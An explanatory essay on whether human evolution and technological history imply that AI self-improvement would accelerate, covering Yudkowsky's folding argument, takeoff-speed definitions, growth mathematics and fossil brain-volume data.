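# What human evolution and technological history say about whether intelligence growth accelerates

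## What are the two histories, and what would it mean for intelligence growth to accelerate?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which it transforms the economy. Nobody has seen one, so people try to forecast its speed from past cases in which intelligence, or what it produces, grew. The two most common cases are the evolution of humans from ape ancestors and the progress from stone tools to rockets, which happened mostly while human brains hardly changed.

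Forecasters turn to these two histories because of an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all such activities could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The speed of this explosion would depend on how much new ability each gain in ability makes possible, and human evolution and technology are the longest records we have of that relationship.

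Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" come. Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and notes that many people have since questioned that word. Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of reading the two histories as evidence for a fast takeoff. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) state the idea more loosely, as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Most of the later dispute is about what "fairly rapidly" could mean.

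### The dates

| Event | Approximate date | Time until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lines separate | 6 to 7 million years ago | about 3 million years |
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million years ago | 1.3 million years |
| *Homo erectus* appears | 2 million years ago | 1.7 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 years ago | 290,000 years |
| Farming begins | 9000 BC | 5,700 years |
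| Writing begins | 3300 BC | 5,000 years |
| Industrial Revolution begins | AD 1760 | 200 years |
| Humans land on the Moon | AD 1969 | |

The early dates are uncertain. Genetic estimates for the split from the chimpanzee line range from about five to ten million years ago. Some archaeologists question the oldest reported tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya; the next oldest are between 2.6 and 3 million years old. For farming, Daniel Kokotajlo uses a date of around 9000 BC in a study of past world output for the research group AI Impacts.

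Whoever made the first stone tools had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, so the second history is not quite the journey from stone tools to rockets with the same brain that people often describe. Brains and tools changed together for about three million years, and a brain of modern size appeared only with *Homo sapiens*. Only the last 300,000 years can therefore show what a nearly constant brain achieves. Within that period the gaps in the table shrink from 290,000 years to 200, while the three earlier gaps are all of the same order of magnitude.

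The shrinking gaps may be a sign of acceleration, but they depend on which events are listed, and recent events tend to look more important. Adding handaxes, the control of fire and stone-tipped spears, which all came before farming, would partly fill the early gaps.

### Optimisers and what they make

Natural selection and engineering work by quite different mechanisms, so comparing them requires a term that covers both. Yudkowsky uses "optimisation process" to mean a process that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possibilities. In his example, almost no other arrangement of a car's atoms would drive, so a working car is extremely improbable unless something has been searching for it.

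Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, also proposed a way to measure this. The measure is the number of times the set of all possible designs must be halved to get down to the fraction that are at least as good as the one the process produced. If one random design in a million would do as well, the answer is about 20 bits, since 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. This measures how rare the result is. Arguments about speed also need a measure of effort, and for that purpose optimisation power means the amount of searching done per unit of time. A kennel that breeds and races a thousand greyhounds a year has roughly ten times the optimisation power of one that does so with a hundred. In natural selection, optimisation power is usually called selection pressure.

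The greyhound also illustrates the difference between two levels. The dog is on the object level, which is what a process designs, and breeding is on the meta level, which is the process itself. A faster greyhound doesn't speed up breeding, but a faster computer chip can speed up chip design, because engineers use chips to design chips. Yudkowsky's argument depends on what happens when the thing being designed does all of the designing.

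### Three kinds of growth

The everyday meaning of "accelerate" is too loose for this debate. The table shows three quantities that all start at 100 and reach 150 after one year.

| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: 50 more each year | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Exponential: 50% more each year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
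| Superexponential: 50% more, then 100%, 150%, 200% | 100 | 150 | 300 | 750 | 2,250 |

Growth at a constant rate adds the same amount in every period, so it slows down in percentage terms. The 50 units added in the fourth year, for example, are a gain of only 20%. Exponential growth keeps the percentage fixed. Its yearly gains get larger, which is a kind of acceleration, but each doubling takes the same time, about 1.7 years in the table. In superexponential growth, the percentage itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

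The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. It adds more each year than the year before, but its doubling time stays about the same, and people don't usually call this an explosion. Forecasters who predict an intelligence explosion expect doubling times to shrink.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how fast such a curve can rise. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then software minds running on those computers replace them. The first doubling takes 18 months. The software minds then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 9 months, the third takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings are complete after 36 months. Physical limits would intervene long before then, so Yudkowsky does not offer this as a forecast. He concludes only that researchers who could speed up their own thinking ought to make progress substantially faster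 than researchers who cannot. Some superexponential curves, including the one in the table if it continued forever by the same rule, never reach infinity on any particular date.

### The choice of scale

Whether a series accelerates depends on the units used to plot it, and chess ratings are a clear example. In the Elo system, a given gap in points between two players corresponds to the same expected score at any level. Yudkowsky observes that when a given chess program receives exponentially more computing power, its search depth rises linearly, and its rating seems to do the same. If the computing power doubles every two years, the program gains about the same number of points each time, so its rating grows at a constant rate. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Ignoring draws, every 400 points gained multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same program's odds grow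 exponentially.

Hardware is a third possible measure, but it can be misleading. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a chess rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program on an ordinary desktop processor, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. With that 500-point lead, Deep Rybka 3 would be expected to score about 95% against Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power.

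The human record has the same ambiguity, because the answer depends on whether intelligence is measured by brain size or by what people produce. Brain volume slightly more than tripled in six or seven million years, from around 400 cubic centimetres, the size of a chimpanzee's brain, to around 1,350. It has not risen in the last 300,000 years, so by this measure growth stopped long before farming. Growth in world output, however, has sped up greatly since 10,000 BC. In the estimates that Kokotajlo used, output took 6,000 years to double, from 10,000 to 4000 BC, and then doubled again in 1,000 years. At a present-day growth rate of about 3% a year, it doubles in 23 years.

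Any quantity that keeps rising can be plotted as a straight line on one scale and as an exponential on another. For lengths or weights this would be a trick, because a metre is the same amount of length everywhere, but intelligence has no such unit. IQ tests set the average at 100 and score people relative to others their age, so they can't measure how far a chimpanzee is from a human, or a human from some future machine. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes on this point, thinks the key question is whether an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, but "equal" has no definite meaning until someone defines a unit of intelligence.

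Yudkowsky uses bits as a rough unit for how narrow a target a search has hit, but he concedes that this narrowness does not correspond very directly to most of what we can observe in history. No one knows how many bits there are in a handaxe or a Saturn V. He lists many growth curves, some straight, some exponential and some flatter than either, and concludes that they do not follow one grand law. They measure returns on different kinds of investment, and all of them can be true together.

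Anyone who claims that intelligence growth has accelerated, or will, has to say what they are measuring. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the evolutionary evidence, criticises the debate for switching between several measures: skill at a game, gross domestic product, and how easily an AI system could come to dominate the world. The last is the most relevant to risk and the hardest to plot. Elapsed time is a more robust measure. If a process takes ten years to get from one recognisable level of ability to another and two years to reach the next, those durations stay the same however the levels are labelled. Someone still has to choose the levels, as with the milestones in the timeline.

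### What "takeoff speed" runs together

Even once we agree on a measure, "how fast will takeoff be?" could mean four different questions. Does growth accelerate, so that doubling times shrink? Does ability jump far above its earlier trend, which forecasters call a discontinuity? How much calendar time does takeoff take? And does one project get far ahead of the others?

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the arguments about risk from advanced AI, distinguishes between these, using economic growth in place of calendar time. It classifies the public positions of Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson as follows, with an imagined sceptic for comparison.

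| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI improve AI explosively? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a jump around human level, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast does the economy then grow? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way up | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way up | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
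| Do many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that AI will improve AI explosively but disagree about whether there will be a jump. Hanson expects no intelligence explosion, but he still expects an economy that doubles within months, far faster than any on record, so his view doesn't fit on a single scale from slow to fast.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to distinguish a jump from a fast rise, since the two are easy to confuse. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no point much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses Tom Davidson's forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measures takeoff from the time when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by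 their economic value in 2020, to the time when it could automate all of them. He expects this to take about three years and significantly superhuman systems to follow within another year, with no jump at any point.

The length of a takeoff also depends on the starting point. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it from roughly human-level AI to systems vastly more intelligent than present-day humanity combined. He calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. By Bostrom's definition, most of Davidson's three years would come before the takeoff started, and the rest might be a year or less.

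Usage is so unsettled that "slow takeoff" has become a confusing label. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that it mixes up how smooth the change is with how soon it comes, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth takeoff may well begin earlier than a sharp one, since weaker systems would already be speeding up research and changing the economy.

### Christiano's doubling test

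*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) offers the most widely used attempt to define the terms precisely. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, a doubling in eight years should come before a doubling in two. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff includes several years of growth about six times as fast as today's.

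Kokotajlo applied the same ratio to the past, asking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier within four times as many. He found two cases, the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and the one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. He considers the second less certain because the figures for that period are so sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not meet this test, so by this standard it was a slow takeoff. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are also reconstructed from very little data, so both cases are doubtful. At most, they show that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would not be entirely unprecedented.

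The test has the advantage that statisticians already measure output, but output may lag behind the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually but makes up a tiny part of the economy until AI is close to transforming it. Output would then surge suddenly despite the gradual progress.

How likely that is depends on how fast AI output grows, as a commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* pointed out. If AI can replace human workers perfectly, total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output is also 1. AI output then rises to 3, and the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total had already grown from about 1.01 to 2. A little ordinary human growth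 is enough to complete that earlier doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is an eighth of human output. AI has added only about 12% to the total in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output followed an unbroken exponential in both cases.

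## How does the argument get from a steady optimiser to an accelerating one?

Yudkowsky set out the argument from the two histories in a 2008 blog post, *Optimization and the Singularity*, which now appears on the website Read the Sequences as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Hanson answered it with a post called "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism," and a later collection by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues reprints both. The argument has four premises:

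1. Natural selection, and later the human brain, searched for designs at a roughly constant rate.
2. The designs they found improved at an accelerating rate all the same, because each invention opened the way to others.
3. The optimiser itself stayed almost untouched. Genes hardly ever change how natural selection works, and no technology has yet redesigned the brain.
4. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such protected part, so each gain in its ability would also speed up the search for the next gain.

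Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI's progress, plotted over time, would look nothing like Earth's history so far. An AI too weak to improve itself would stall, while one strong enough to do so would improve faster and faster, since even optimisers that never changed had produced accelerating results.

He takes the idea of a protected part from programming. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, which can become arbitrarily complicated without changing it. Natural selection plays this role for genes. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it, but nothing in its anatomy changes that cycle. The cat's brain also does some optimising, but what it learns is lost when the cat dies. Human brains were the first whose products accumulated over generations and included every kind of artefact, and the brain is the interpreter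 for those products.

Yudkowsky admits some exceptions. Cells, DNA and sexual reproduction changed how natural selection works, and writing and science changed how people think. He regards these as shallow changes to the optimiser. For example, the first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not start reasoning by it as a result. Yet a new and faster epoch followed each of these changes. This is some of the best historical support for his argument, because if shallow changes to an optimiser made so much difference, deeper ones might make far more.

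The claim that the search ran at a constant rate is more doubtful. For humans, it holds at most for each individual brain, since the number of brains has grown enormously. For natural selection, a commenter on *Optimization and the Singularity* pointed out that a creature's whole ecosystem selects it, and the ecosystem is hardly simpler than the creature. He added that evolution simulated in simple environments tends to peter out. If he is right, natural selection was never wholly separate from its products, because predators, prey and rivals do part of the selecting.

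### Why the calendar is the wrong axis

Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, plotted against time. The line kept the same slope past the point where a $1,000 computer would match a billion human brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would supply the inventions needed to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster.

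He imagines minds that think a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and get through the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in less than 21 hours. It would be strange to expect them to need the usual 18 months to design the next generation of chips, because calendar time is a good proxy for effort only while the effort per year stays the same.

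Yudkowsky therefore draws a graph with the optimisation put in on the bottom axis and the product that comes out on the vertical axis. Natural selection and human engineering each trace a curve, and the height of the curve does not affect how fast the optimiser moves along the bottom axis. A self-improving AI might face the same curve, with each step of improvement as hard as before, but the height it had reached would determine how fast it moved along the bottom axis. He calls this folding the graph in on itself.

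In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he calls such analogies "at best good for qualitative predictions" and adds that other beliefs, which he had not yet explained, guided his choice of analogy. The equations below can therefore show only whether the qualitative prediction follows from his premises, not when a takeoff would happen.

### Folding in, case by case

Let y be the total research work done so far, and let s be the research speed of the system being improved, meaning the amount of work it could do per unit of time. The curve that relates them is s = R(y). When an outside optimiser does one unit of work per unit of time, y is simply the time elapsed, and s rises along the curve at a steady pace. When the system does its own research instead, work accumulates at the speed the system has reached:

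dy/dt = R(y)

The left-hand side is the rate at which y grows, so how that rate changes depends on the shape of R. A convenient family of curves is R(y) = y^a. Doubling the work then multiplies the speed by 2^a, which is a doublings, so a is what forecasters call returns to research, or r. Both versions in the table start with y = 1 and a speed of 1.

| Returns | First three doublings of speed, outside optimiser | First three doublings, folded in | Growth of speed when folded in |
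|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/3 | 7, 56, 448 | 4.5, 18, 72 | Slower than a constant rate |
| a = 1/2 | 3, 12, 48 | 2, 4, 8 | Constant rate |
| a = 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | Exponential |
| a = 2 | 0.41, 0.59, 0.83 | 0.29, 0.21, 0.15 | Superexponential, infinite at time 1 |

Under the square-root law, a = 1/2, each doubling of speed takes four times as much work as the one before. An outside optimiser therefore needs four times as long for each doubling, while a system doing its own research needs only twice as long, because it is already working twice as fast. Folding in halves the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, whatever a is. Doubling times therefore shrink only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, which means that a is greater than 1.

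Solving the equation gives the exact curves. For any a other than 1,

y^(1−a) = 1 + (1−a)t

When a is below 1, the speed eventually grows as t^(a/(1−a)), which is the square root of time for a = 1/3, time itself for a = 1/2, and the cube of time for a = 3/4. When a equals 1, y grows as e^t, like compound interest. When a is above 1, y^(1−a) shrinks as y grows, and it reaches zero at time 1/(a−1), when y becomes infinite.

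Folding in speeds up all these curves, but it produces an explosion only when returns are better than proportional. Yudkowsky thinks that natural selection climbed a "linear or moderately superlinear" curve, with intelligence rising at least in proportion to selection pressure. If intelligence and research speed were the same thing, folding in would turn a linear curve into an exponential one, and any shrinking of doubling times would have to come from the "moderately superlinear" part.

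The argument needs two relationships, one from optimisation to intelligence and one from intelligence back to optimisation, and the evolution of the human brain is evidence about only the first. Suppose that intelligence on some scale did rise in proportion to the work put in. The folded curve reaches infinity if research speed rises with the square of intelligence on that scale, but it is a straight line if research speed rises only with the square root.

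### Minds that run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's software researchers, whose doublings were all complete after 36 months, are a case of very steep returns. He works out the mathematics in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from 2008. If computer speed doubles with every 18 months of research, it grows exponentially in y, which is eventually faster than any power of y. In suitable units the folded equation is dy/dt = e^y, and its solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at the finite time C.

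Doubling times of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on add up to 36 months, but this assumes that each speed-up arrives all at once at the end of a doubling. If the researchers get faster continuously, the first doubling takes about 13 months and the whole series about 26.

To allow for physical limits, Yudkowsky changes the curve R and folds it in as before. Suppose that chips would have stopped improving in 2020 and started again in 2030 after a difficult breakthrough. If the researchers already think 64 times as fast as we do, they still experience ten years of stagnation, but only 57 days pass for us. If a permanent ceiling allowed just ten doublings, the researchers would reach it shortly before the 36 months were up, when they would be about a thousand times as fast as they were at the start. They would get no faster after that, so a high ceiling prevents infinite speed but still allows most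 of the rise.

The 2020 date was only an illustration, but chip progress has slowed. Fortune (2024) reports that the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years, because transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Anyone repeating the calculation today would have to start from a slower rate of progress.

Delays that don't shrink are a bigger problem for the example than a distant ceiling. Yudkowsky assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the minds that use them, and if these were the limiting factor, he would replace R with their rate of progress. But suppose half of the original 18 months is spent on building and testing that no one can speed up. Successive doublings then take 18 months, 13.5, 11.25 and so on, but never less than nine. Growth approaches an ordinary exponential, twice as fast as Moore's law, instead of exploding. Any fixed delay has this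 effect, however short, although a delay of one day would still allow extremely fast growth.

That is one reason Yudkowsky does not rely on chips. In the takeoff he expects, an AI first rewrites its own software or takes over more of the computers that already exist, and neither requires a new factory. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, similarly separates feedback through software from feedback through chip technology and chip production. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the software loop could sustain itself with a constant amount of hardware, and notes that sceptics expect hardware research and production to hold progress back.

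### When folding in makes progress slower

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that folding in doesn't always lead to an explosion, and added that with sublinear returns the folded version will be slower than the original.

The table above contradicts this. Returns are sublinear for a = 1/3 and a = 1/2, yet the folded version is faster from the start in both cases. The outside optimiser supplies one unit of work per unit of time and the self-improving system supplies R(y), so folding in slows things down only while R(y) is less than 1. With a power law, that means while y is less than 1, whatever the value of a. Yudkowsky's remark is therefore true for a time if the system starts out slower than the optimiser it replaces. How long depends on the returns,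 as the following figures show for a system that starts at y = 0.01.

| Returns | Speed at the start | Time until it matches the outside optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1/3 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| a = 1/2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| a = 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| a = 2 | 0.0001 | 99 |

The sublinear cases catch up soonest. With a = 1/2, the folded version works faster than the outside optimiser after 1.8 units of time and has done more total work after 3.6. With a = 2, it does almost nothing for 99 units, then reaches infinity within one more. Steep returns make a weak system even weaker because the curve that rises sharply above 1 is almost flat near zero.

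Folding in slows progress for good only when R levels off below the speed of the outside optimiser. One of Yudkowsky's own examples comes close to this. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes that code run faster. An optimising compiler can speed itself up once, but running it on itself again doesn't help because it would make the same changes.

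All this assumes that the outside optimiser stops work when the system takes over. If human researchers carry on alongside it, the equation becomes dy/dt = 1 + R(y), and progress is never slower than before. With a = 2 and the same weak start at 0.01, the system needs 100 units of time to reach infinity on its own, but only 1.56 with steady outside help, because the humans keep improving it while it is too weak to improve itself much.

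### Why the fizzle series stops

Some people expect self-improvement to die out almost at once, an outcome Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. In his account of their argument, there are so many possible designs that each equal step in performance takes several times as much searching as the last. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself therefore gains only log(w). If it puts that gain back into improving itself, it reaches log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on.

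With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first term is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. The third exceeds the second by less than 0.00001. Self-improvement appears to end after one round, which raises performance by about 0.1%.

But in this series w never changes. The AI does 1,000 units of work once, and every later round adds its latest gain to that same 1,000. A researcher who gets slightly better at research keeps working, so next year's work adds to this year's. The folding equation describes a continuing flow of work like this, while the series describes a fixed amount.

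With the same logarithmic returns, the folding equation becomes dy/dt = log(y). An AI starting at y = 1,000 initially does 6.908 units of work per unit of time, and its speed rises for as long as it runs. To double that speed, it has to raise y to a million, which takes about 78,000 units of time, compared with about 145,000 at its original speed. To double it again, it has to raise y to a trillion, which takes about 38 billion units of time.

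So logarithmic returns do rule out an explosion, as the pessimists say, but because each doubling takes vastly longer than the last, not because the series converges. A series built the same way would also converge for some laws that produce steady growth when improvements feed back into research. Under the square-root law, for instance, a fixed 1,000 units of work yields 31.6, then 32.1, and then hardly anything more, yet a continuing flow of work raises research speed at a constant rate forever.

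### Critical mass

Yudkowsky sorts the positions using the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split atoms and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is less than 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is more than 1.

Applied to AI, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. With k = 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to a further 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, to a total of 2. With k = 0.9, the total is 10. At k = 1 or above, the total has no limit unless k falls later. A fizzle means k is below 1. Yudkowsky uses "combustion" for k slightly above 1, as in the world economy, where people keep reinvesting their gains. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. An explosion needs k well above 1 and a short time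 between rounds of improvement.

The time per round can matter more than k, as the first nuclear reactor showed. In Chicago in December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi brought a pile to k = 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes, and he shut it down after 28 minutes. He had time because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission come out after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky makes the same point about investments. If gains can be reinvested immediately, an investment that returns 1.001 times the money every hour is far better than one that returns 100 times the money in a year, because the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000 times the money over the year.

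From this he derives a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy, in which a self-improving mind without outside help will either get stuck, as all AI systems had when he wrote in 2013, or break through into a fast intelligence explosion. Some minds might make slow and steady progress in between, but he thinks this range need not be wide and that any mind in it would be moving towards the explosion. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, he made the stronger claim that only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would produce a gentle takeoff.

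His claim holds when a is above 1. A system with a = 2 and a weak start spends 99% of its time looking stuck and the last 1% exploding. But when a is below 1, the system never gets stuck or explodes. Its speed keeps rising while its doubling times lengthen, and this is true for every value of a between 0 and 1, which is not a narrow range. Exponential growth doesn't have to look stuck or explosive either, because the growth rate m in the equation dy/dt = my could be 3% a year or 3% a second.

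Another reason Yudkowsky doubts that AI would improve at a pace people find comfortable is that computers and brains work at very different speeds. Human timescales are a small part of the possible range, so an AI's progress would fall within them only by luck. This is a reasonable point about hardware, but it is independent of folding in. It is also weaker while people still do much of the work, since their pace sets a minimum speed for progress and their delays can hold it back. The dichotomy is about minds that improve without outside help, so it doesn't cover an AI in a company full of researchers.

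### Don't people improve themselves already?

The fourth premise treats self-improvement as new. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, denied this. He argued that chip engineers use computers to design better computers, so Moore's law is already a case of self-improvement, and that people have improved their own abilities through tools and culture for thousands of years. For example, a person with a phone can answer questions they couldn't answer without one.

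*Sustained Strong Recursion* is largely an answer to him. Yudkowsky compares such improvements to a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it, then buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends that too. His money has earned him more money, but his income rises only to $100,500 and stays there. For compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting a good part of whatever he gains. A simple test is whether giving him an unexpected $10,000 would raise his income in later years.

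Yudkowsky applied the same test to Intel, then the leading chipmaker. Suppose its engineers in 2008 could use only computers of the kind available in 1998, or had sealed computers from 2018 that they could run but not take apart. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would go from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. For researchers whose minds ran on their own chips, chips six doublings ahead would make everything go 64 times as fast. He concluded that Intel's feedback loop was weak, but he invited anyone who worked there to correct him.

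A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, wrote that more computing power leads to faster progress and that the relationship is probably close to linear. The speed of a chip depends on its slowest signal paths, which engineers find by simulating the physics of the circuit. A better simulation lets them leave less margin for error, but computing power usually limits how good the simulation can be. Intel could not simply have linked up more old computers, because few people can write software that runs efficiently on large numbers of processors. Jed estimated that design cycles might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known chip design depended so heavily on simulation.

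Jed's answer does not settle how much Moore's law would have changed. The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which requires many physical experiments, and Jed cautiously assumed that computing power would not speed this up at all. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was getting ever smaller circuits to work reliably. The speed of individual processors stopped rising in about 2004. If chip design depended closely on that speed, Moore's law should have faltered, but according to Yudkowsky, transistor density was still on track in 2013. This was not a clean test, though, because chips with several processors had kept total computing power growing.

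Tyler objected instead that the thought experiment is too narrow. Intel's chips help people all over the world write software, design components and share knowledge, and Intel's engineers then use the results. Taking away the engineers' own computers would leave nearly all of this in place. A fair test would take newer computers away from everybody, and Yudkowsky's guess of a one-month delay would then look much less plausible.

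Suppose that doubling the speed of computers makes chip research 2^b times as fast. Yudkowsky's guess of 19 months implies that b is about 0.01, while Jed's "close to linear" would put it near 1 for chip design, though not for manufacturing. The observed 18-month doublings already include this effect, so moving the researchers onto their own chips adds only the part of the feedback that was missing. If a power law with this partial feedback produced the steady doublings, the time to infinity is 26/(1−b) months instead of 26. That is about 26 months for b = 0.01, 52 months for b = 0.5, and nearly 22 years for b = 0.9. Accounting for the growing number of engineers, which also helped keep the doublings steady, would probably lengthen these times further.

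When b = 1, there is no explosion. The loop is already closed, and a closed loop with proportional returns produces steady exponential growth. The strength of Tyler's objection therefore depends on how much of the progress so far came from tools that speed up research. If very little did, an AI that improves itself would add a powerful new source of growth. If nearly all of it did, we can already see roughly what self-improvement can do from the history of technology.

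## Did each step from ape to human need more evolution than the last?

The argument for acceleration depends on whether natural selection avoided steeply diminishing returns on the way from ape to human. Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to argue that it did. By his dates, going from *Australopithecus*, a group of small-brained human relatives that walked upright, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If each step had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second step should have taken 32 million years.

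Other dates give much the same result. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) places the first members of *Australopithecus* at about 4.2 million years ago. With that date and the timeline above, the first step took about 2.2 million years and the second about 1.7 million.

Yudkowsky uses this interval argument to predict how AI research will go. He would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, because natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence, and thinks that anyone who could bake the cake should manage the icing. He admits that engineers might find chimpanzee-level intelligence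 unusually easy to build and the remaining step nearly as hard as evolution did, but he sees no evidence for such an irregular pattern.

How much the intervals prove depends on when we start counting. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the total selection so far by the same factor. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. If we count from then, the 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* added less than 0.6% to the total, and another equal gain would have taken 3.22 million years. So even with logarithmic returns, we would expect the two intervals to be nearly the same length. Intervals this short, at the end of such a long history, can rule out a sudden steep rise in difficulty near the human level, but they can't distinguish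 gently diminishing returns from constant ones.

If this logarithmic explanation of the record is right, the whole gain from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* would be about a hundredth of the gain from doubling total selection. Anyone who thinks the mental gap between apes and humans is large will find that hard to accept, though some of the gap may be due to culture rather than brains.

### Measuring the steps with skulls

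The interval argument also works only if the two passages brought similar gains in intelligence. *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* are names people gave to fossils, and the species may not be evenly spaced in intelligence. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to have progressed at a constant rate or somewhat faster, though he admits that this is "waving my hands."

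Brain volume is the easiest of these to check. The volumes below come from Tattersall and colleagues, and most of the dates come from Chu's *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy* (2024).

| Species | When it lived | Mean brain volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360 to 370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
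| *Homo habilis* | 2.8 to 1.7 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative of *Homo erectus* | 2.0 to 1.4 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 430,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago | from 300,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
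| *Homo sapiens* today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Mean brain volume rose by 379 ml from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster*, and by 505 ml from *Homo ergaster* to people today. If brain volume is even a rough guide to intelligence, neither step was ten times as large as the other, so the choice of markers does not invalidate the argument.

Brain volume may not be a good guide, however. Tattersall and colleagues point out that the brains of *Australopithecus* did not grow noticeably even after stone tools were invented. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 ml but could make sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The same review closely links early human brain growth to growth in body weight. Brains grew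 more independently of bodies only in the last 500,000 years or so.

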